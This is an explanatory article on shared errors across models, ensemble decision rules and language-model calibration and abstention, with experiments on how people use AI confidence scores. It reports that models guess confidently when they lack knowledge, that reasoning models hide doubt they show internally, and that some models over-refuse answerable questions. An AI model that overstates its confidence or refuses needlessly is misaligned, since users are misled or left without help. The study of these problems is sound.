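On a yes-or-no question, two models that disagree cannot both be right, so each disagreement exposes an error. How much reassurance their agreement gives depends on how often they fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

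Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose model 1 is wrong on 10% of scans, model 2 is wrong on 5%, and both read 1,000 scans:

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Model 2's error rate when they disagree | Error rate when they agree |
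|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 5 | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Partly shared (ρ about 0.3) | 25 | 100 | 25% | 2.8% |
| Shared as far as possible (ρ about 0.7) | 50 | 50 | 0% | 5.3% |

If the errors are independent, agreement is strong evidence, since when both models give the same answer, it is wrong only 0.6% of the time. With a correlation of about 0.3, half of model 2's errors go unnoticed because model 1 repeats them. In the last row, model 1 is wrong wherever model 2 is, so agreement gives no reassurance and the doctor would do best to ignore model 1.

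Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models, in part on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. This overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so agreement between better models may not be more trustworthy.

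This overlap limits how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions. It cites earlier work that puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

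Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been more than 94.8% accurate. The pairwise correlations had predicted that all the models would be wrong on only about 2%. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems, but pairwise correlations are a poor guide in general, because they don't show whether different pairs fail on the same problems. For example, three models could each fail on two of four problems, with every pair sharing exactly one failure. If all three pairs share the same failure, every model fails on that problem, but if each pair shares a different one, at least one model solves each problem.

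Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in using models from different families to guard against shared errors. They used readings of the models' internal states to judge whether claims were true. With one type of reading, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less similar model may also be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

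Checking models' answers for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. In tests on the models' answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

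### Multiplicity in decisions about one person

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The ambiguity, the share of people on whom at least two models disagreed, was about 30%, with most of the conflict near the threshold between the two labels.

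These models agreed much more than their accuracy alone guaranteed, because their errors overlapped. The five lung models, which make 12 errors between them, illustrate this. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible over the ten scans, two randomly chosen models would agree 56% of the time. They actually agree 80% of the time because eight of the errors fall on scans 7 and 10, which shows that high agreement can be a sign of shared mistakes.

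Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements between the 78 models in the inmate's favour, by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model produces. This rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the models the search started from, but it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. Averaged over the two groups, it was more accurate than combining the models or picking one at random. The test covered only predictions, so it does not show what prison staff would decide with them.

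The same results allow a rough estimate of how often unanimous predictions are wrong. The lowest-risk rule was wrong about 29% of all the people tested. It labels everyone in the disputed 30% as low risk, so its errors in that group are the people who reoffend. If that group reoffended at the overall rate of 29%, it would account for about 9 of the 29 percentage points of error. The other 20 points would come from the 70% of people on whom all 78 models agreed, so unanimous predictions would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

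This matters for a proposal by Frohnapfel and colleagues to use multiplicity as a measure of how reliable a system is for one individual, partly to meet the EU AI Act's provisions on accuracy for specific persons. Their conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.4 for scans 4 and 7 and 0 for scan 10. Developers would supply a tool that calculates the ratio for each new person, and the organisation using the system would involve a human when the ratio is high. Such a tool is practical because it works with any type of model and can be used before the outcome is known.

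A high conflict ratio is a good reason not to rely on the system for that person, but a ratio of zero is a much weaker reason to rely on it. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that zero may mean the developers tried too narrow a range of models, and the unanimous errors in Catalonia and on scan 10 are another reason for caution. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the models' scores with a test of whether small changes to the input alter the prediction. In their experiments, fewer errors escaped human review with groups of models than with a single model, though referrals increased moderately. They acknowledge that models can agree and still be wrong.

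### Deciding when the models conflict

When models conflict and someone still has to act, a common solution is to average them. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, three philosophers who worked with scientists at an insurance company, recommend an alternative in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their confidence approach, based on a theory by Brian Hill, requires more important decisions to hold up across a wider set of models.

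Their example is an insurer selling a single contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Keeping that sum in reserve costs $5,000, so the minimum price is $5,000 plus $100,000 times the probability of a hit. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, a more technical account, uses invented results from ten models, ranked by how well they reproduce past storms:

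| Model | Probability of a hit | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 0.71% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.74% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.61% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 0.83% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.86% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0.91% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 1.6% |

The weighted average is 0.72%, which gives a price of $5,720. Insurers who distrust the average often add a safety margin of their own. Doubling the probability, for example, raises the price to $6,440. The confidence approach replaces this guesswork with five steps:

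1. Start with the best model and add the others in order of rank. The range of probabilities widens from 0.70% alone to 0.61–0.92%.
2. Sort the ranges into levels of confidence. Here, ranges from up to four models earn low confidence, those from five to eight earn medium, and those from nine or ten earn high. Keep the narrowest range at each level.
3. Rate the stakes from 0 to 1. This contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer chooses 0.75.
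4. Find the level of confidence that the insurer's own policy requires for those stakes.
5. Set a price that covers the worst probability in the range for that level.

| Stakes | Confidence required | Models used | Range | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Low | Best one | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Medium | Best five | 0.68–0.76% | $5,760 |
| Above 0.9 | High | Best nine | 0.61–0.91% | $5,910 |

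With stakes of 0.75, the price is $5,760. The levels can also reflect knowledge that the ranking leaves out. In the example, high confidence was going to start at eight models, which would have made the price depend on model 8. The modellers doubted that model because its developers had built it for another region, so the insurer moved the boundary to nine.

Averaging hides how much the models disagree. If all models have equal weight, ten that give 0.72% produce the same price as five that give 0.10% and five that give 1.34%. A cautious insurer using the full range would charge $5,720 in the first case and $6,340 in the second. The average also depends on exact weights, which are hard to justify with a record of only about 300 storms and dozens of competing ways to score a forecast. The confidence approach can work with just a ranking or, if even that is unreliable, with the distance of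 each model's result from a central one.

The confidence approach discards information too. At low stakes it uses one model and ignores the other nine. At high stakes the price depends on model 9, which has a weight of only 1.7%. The decision-maker also has to judge the stakes and choose how cautious to be. Roussos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because managers and shareholders can settle those questions while scientists assess the models. But the worst case depends on whose losses are counted. The insurer plans for the highest probability because it pays for the damage, whereas Singh and Castillo choose the lowest risk score because an overestimate would harm the inmate.

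Neither method can correct an error that all the models share. If the five best hurricane models agree closely because they rely on the same short storm record, the medium-confidence range will be too narrow and the price too low. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* discusses an argument by the climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues that today's climate models are so interdependent that their agreement adds no confidence. On that view, even the widest range deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a range wider than any the models support, and there would be little to guide how much wider to make it.

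## How well current language models know when they are wrong

Comparing models cannot reveal the errors they share, and a decision-maker often has only one model to consult. That model's uncertainty signal helps only if the model is wrong more often when the signal shows more uncertainty. An image classifier automatically gives a probability for each diagnosis, but a language model produces text, so designers have to extract a confidence signal from it, which they can do in several ways.

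### Token probabilities and stated numbers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, a designer can read the probabilities of the four letters just before the model answers, rescale them so they add up to 100%, and use the highest as the confidence score.

Historically, the probabilities that models gave their answers were a good guide to accuracy just after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, so an overconfident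 model can reduce its penalty by making its probabilities less extreme. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses instead, so this pressure to correct overconfidence can disappear.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is free text. A model may divide probability between "5 mg" and "five milligrams" although they mean the same thing, so a low probability may reflect only the choice of wording. Some services also don't supply token probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, queried five models through a cloud service that returned none.

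A simpler method, which can be used with any model, is to instruct the model to answer the question and then state, from 0 to 100, how likely the answer is to be right. This number is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually gave lower numbers for wrong answers than for right ones, but often gave high numbers for both. DeepSeek with little reasoning gave nearly the same average number for right and wrong answers.

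Models can be far too confident on very hard questions. Kalai and colleagues updated their work in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It reports that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. No model then got even 30% right, so calibration errors that large could come only from high confidence in mostly wrong answers.

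### Doubt in the wording

People usually see only the hedges a model includes without prompting, such as "I think" or "might", and not either kind of number. To test whether models hedge more often when they are wrong, researchers ask them factual questions without mentioning confidence, have raters mark each answer as hedged or not, and check the answers against a key.

In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues measured how often five open-weight models, which anyone can download, hedged their answers to 142 questions. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so someone who double-checked only the hedged answers would miss about three in four errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

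These figures may understate what the models can do. The instructions were to answer concisely, which may discourage hedging, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact may invent a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistency as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer.

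Semantic entropy turns this into a score:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model, so that "5 mg" and "five milligrams" count as one answer.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if they split 4–3–2–1, it is about 1.28. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as Ding's results on consistent answers showed.

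The *Nature* article tested a stripped-down relative of this method on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The article reports accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, from which the approximate numbers of wrong answers follow:

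| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Error rate among answers given, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. That is a much more useful signal than the hedges in Sadi and colleagues' experiment, although the models and questions differ. But a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers were wrong, and the check requires three responses from the model for every question.

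### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, by Damani and colleagues. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence, q, between 0 and 1.
2. A program checks the answer.
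3. The model earns a point if the answer is right, minus a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer or q² for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 0.95 raises the average to about 0.27, because the large penalty for a confident error outweighs the small gain when the answer is right.

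Rewards of this type can improve discrimination as well as calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a Qwen3 model and tested it on competition mathematics. After training, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the untrained version's or other leading models' did. In most of those other models, accuracy barely changed with stated confidence, and only OpenAI's already stated confidence that separated right from wrong answers. Mathematics suits the method because a program can check the answers. The training may not help as much with diagnoses, for which reliable answers are scarcer.

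When a model gives a confidence score, someone still has to decide what score is too low to rely on. Developers can instead train the model with the option to abstain, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, but a fixed penalty suits only one tolerance for risk. Wu and colleagues therefore stated the required confidence in the prompt, but reported that their models did not learn to behave differently when the requirement changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proposes a training method meant to overcome this, so that one model could answer freely in a brainstorming session and abstain more often in a clinic.

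### Questions without a definite answer

Some questions call for abstention however much a model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, of six kinds. The examples below illustrate them:

| Kind | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many Romans had asthma in the year 100? |
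| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Which antibiotic cures influenza? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the health minister now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is a longer life better than a more comfortable one? |
| Underspecified context | The case lacks a necessary detail | How much of a drug, at 5 mg per kg, should this dog get? (no weight) |
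| Underspecified intent | The meaning of the question is unclear | What is the normal pressure? |

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A language model scored the responses and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The 20 models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama.

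Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost absent on a medical dataset with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse. When a question lacked a necessary detail, both models often invented it. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, so some of that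 doubt did not reach the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem but fail to say so.

A training stage that rewards only answers a program can verify as correct probably makes models abstain less. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each training stage, and abstention fell after this one. The evidence that reasoning generally reduces abstention is less complete, because only two models had a direct comparison and varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. Telling models when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

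More recent open-weight models still answer many questions that lack a detail needed to answer them. Sadi and colleagues also asked each of their 142 questions with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe referred to him only as "this chief". The five models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, with little variation. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They hedged their wrong answers about as often in both cases. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Because the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting, these results do not show whether reasoning still reduces abstention.

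### Why tests may reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two steps, starting with pretraining. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

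The second step of the argument is that later training does not remove these errors, because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods by their test scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

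Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. According to the *Nature* article, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions, wrong on 76.8% and gave no answer to 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With instructions always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini.

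The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 only if p is above t. This is Chow's rule turned into a test score. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

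| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9. Stating the rule also reveals overconfidence. The four models in the consistency experiment abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold, but not enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

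### How far the argument goes

The experiment in the *Nature* article shows which behaviour earns higher scores, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers chasing those scores. The drop in abstention in the Tülu models is more direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. But GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can accept lower accuracy and release a model that abstains often.

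Other causes probably contribute. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 finding that one of its models had an internal "I don't know" response switched on by default. A familiar name switched it off, sometimes even when the model lacked the fact requested. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Users may add to the pressure to answer, since participants in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers.

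Models also make mistakes about things they know, which guessing does not explain well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* had models choose between two scientists and tested separately whether they knew the relevant facts about each. With low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 19.0% of the time even when it knew both facts. High effort reduced this to 2.6%, so the remedy in this case was more reasoning rather than more abstention.

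Researchers also disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that errors are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never invent anything but would be useful for very few questions.

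According to the *Nature* article, its proposal has two limits. Real users rarely state how confident an answer must be, so a model that follows stated confidence thresholds in a test may still apply one that doesn't suit the stakes of a conversation. The scoring also divides responses into right, wrong and abstained, so it has no category for a suitably hedged guess.

Some laboratories and testers have begun to count errors separately. The *Nature* article cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, for a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gives accuracy on a factual test 10% of the weight in its October 2026 Intelligence Index and avoiding wrong answers on the same test 5%, which is a small incentive. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes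 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that have an option to decline.

### Current rates of wrong answers and abstention

That factual test, AA-Omniscience, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro later took the lead on the same version with 33, and GPT-6 Astra then passed it with 44. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder set, with 67.

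For models with both a published net score and a published accuracy, the share of wrong answers follows by subtraction:

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | October 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

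Errors have fallen steeply, mainly because the models answer more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 declined or gave a partial answer no more often than Fable 5.1, although the questions changed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough. Of the questions Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to more than half, rather than declining or answering in part.

By contrast, Argon and Carbon, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, gave wrong answers in only 4% of the cases they did not get right, the lowest rates on the leaderboard. A low rate means little on its own, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%. Models can also be too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, had the lowest error rate among the answers it gave but refused 57%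 of the questions it should have answered.

The better behaviour for a decision-maker depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a cautious model gets 60 of 100 questions right and, like the two Gemini models, gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or about 1.6 questions. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) would be about 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer instead subtracted 3 points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 75%, the cautious model would score about 55 and Fable 5.2 about 43.

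## Experiments on confidence scores

### Better trust, same accuracy

A confidence score can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones without helping people who see it make better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported an early example. In the study, 72 participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. Everyone had 20 practice cases and learned after each case whether they and the model had been right.

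The scores changed behaviour as intended. Participants who saw no scores switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence, while those who saw them switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. Researchers call this trust calibration, because trust rises and falls with the model's reliability. The effect appeared even among participants who had to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer. However, the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of the final decisions.

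Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the model. The model was right on 75% of the cases and participants on 65%. The model was also more accurate at every level of confidence, so a typical participant would have done best by always following it. When a low score led people to keep their own answer, that answer was on average no better than the model's. Trust rose most when the model's confidence was high, but people already agreed with the model in most of those cases.

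The researchers tried to give half the participants an advantage by telling them that the model did not know marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This changed little, perhaps because a model without that fact was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases, against 84% for the full model. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine people, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

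*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two much larger experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 445 people made yes-or-no predictions about income, credit risk or whether a student would pass. Some had no AI help, some saw the model's answer alone, and some saw the answer with a gauge of its uncertainty. Seeing the answer alone raised accuracy a great deal. Adding the gauge raised it further, but this second gain only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Judging by the statistical tests, it was about a quarter as large as the first.

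The second experiment compared four displays among 600 people. Each display used either a needle or a set of dots to show either a single estimate or a spread of estimates. The researchers expected the fuller displays to work better, but accuracy was about the same with all four. Since everyone saw some form of uncertainty, this experiment could not confirm the gain found in the first experiment.

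Marusich and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but their check does not establish that. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on every copy, and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true outcome. The score was low for right answers and high for wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question this follows from arithmetic, because the squared gap is below 0.25 whenever the model gives the true answer more than a 50% chance. A model that assigned 99% to every answer it chose would pass the same test. The experiment is therefore evidence that showing this model's uncertainty helps, but it does not show that calibration caused the gain.

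Few participants did better than the AI: 2 of the 150 who saw only its answer and 7 of the 148 who also saw the gauge. The researchers point out that people and the model had the same information, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so people had little to add when the model was unsure.

### A gain of 20 points or 2

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, reported a far larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles, while people in a pilot test had solved about 26% without help.

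The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had misleading labels that showed the reverse, and five had a medium label. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points (0 to 4) on those with misleading labels.

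Misleading confidence labels led more people to ignore right advice and to follow wrong advice. For people who started wrong and received right advice, Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds of ending wrong with the odds of ending right. This ratio was 0.54 when the labels fitted the advice and 6.29 when they misled, so people mostly ignored right advice that carried a low confidence label. A similar ratio for people who started right and received wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Following wrong advice probably reduced overall accuracy less than ignoring right advice did, because few participants started with a right answer.

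The contrast between 20 and 2 points comes from comparing confidence labels that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones with labels that do the reverse. It does not measure the value of calibration, which is a property of many answers taken together. Even in a perfectly calibrated system, a fifth of the answers marked 80% are wrong, and this study's rule would count them as miscalibrated. Both kinds of label came from the same AI in the same session, so participants could not know which kind they were seeing.

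The overlap is visible in the published figures, where the ratio of 0.46 appears for both miscalibrated advice and high-confidence advice, because the wrong answers with a misleading label are the same answers as the wrong answers with a high label. The experiment measured how strongly people respond to labels. They followed advice marked high and disregarded advice marked low, and the researchers then sorted the puzzles by whether that response helped.

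Across all 20 puzzles, the labels gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. The published counts imply an AUC between 0.48 and 0.60, no matter how the right and wrong answers were distributed across the three labels. Participants would have lost little by ignoring the labels. Nobody saw the advice without the labels, so the study cannot show whether they helped overall. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

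### Learning to correct a miscalibrated adviser

People who see enough of an adviser's mistakes may stop assuming its stated confidence is accurate. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI considered most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately. Unknown to them, the colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge.

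The AI was right half of the time, and its scores discriminated almost perfectly. Someone who knew the best threshold would have judged it correctly in 97% of rounds. Each of the four groups saw scores on a different scale:

| AI's scale | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
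| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence misled people at first, but by the end they judged the overconfident AI as accurately as the standard one. The reversed scale was much harder. Of the people who saw it, 44% were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

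Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to confidence (w):

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 reads every score as stated. In the model, participants started with estimated averages of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 90% as about 89%.

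After each round, the person compares the believed accuracy v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference changes both quantities:

new b = b + α(g − v)

new w = w + α′(g − v) × log-odds of stated confidence.

The learning rates α and α′ determine how far one surprise moves the person's beliefs. They can differ from each other and can depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. If the AI states 90% and is wrong, the surprise is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. In the overconfident group, the average learning rates after an error are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. This one mistake lowers the person's trust in every score, and they now read 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%.

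Correct answers partly reverse this and mainly increase sensitivity. By round 50, b in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity (w) had risen to about 2.8. A typical participant now read a stated 50% as about 13% and a stated 90% as about 99%. When the scale is reversed, sensitivity has to become negative for people to read the scores correctly. People who learned the pattern reached an average of −2.15, while the rest ended close to 0, which means they ignored the scores. The learners changed their sensitivity after an AI error about 30 times as fast as the others.

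### When feedback is slow or absent

Both updates in this model require the outcome g, so a doctor who never finds out which shadows were tumours would keep reading 90% as about 89%, however often the AI's "90%" answers were wrong. Partial feedback could also mislead, because biopsies reveal false alarms more often than missed tumours. Li and Steyvers tested only immediate feedback, but they expect learning to be harder when people find out the outcome late or never.

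In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants judged which of three US cities appeared in a photograph, with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 70% (well calibrated), 80% (overconfident) or 60% (underconfident), depending on the group. Participants saw ten practice photographs and then 30 test photographs, and received no feedback on either set. In a second experiment, another 126 people received feedback during practice and were told plainly whether their AI was well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident.

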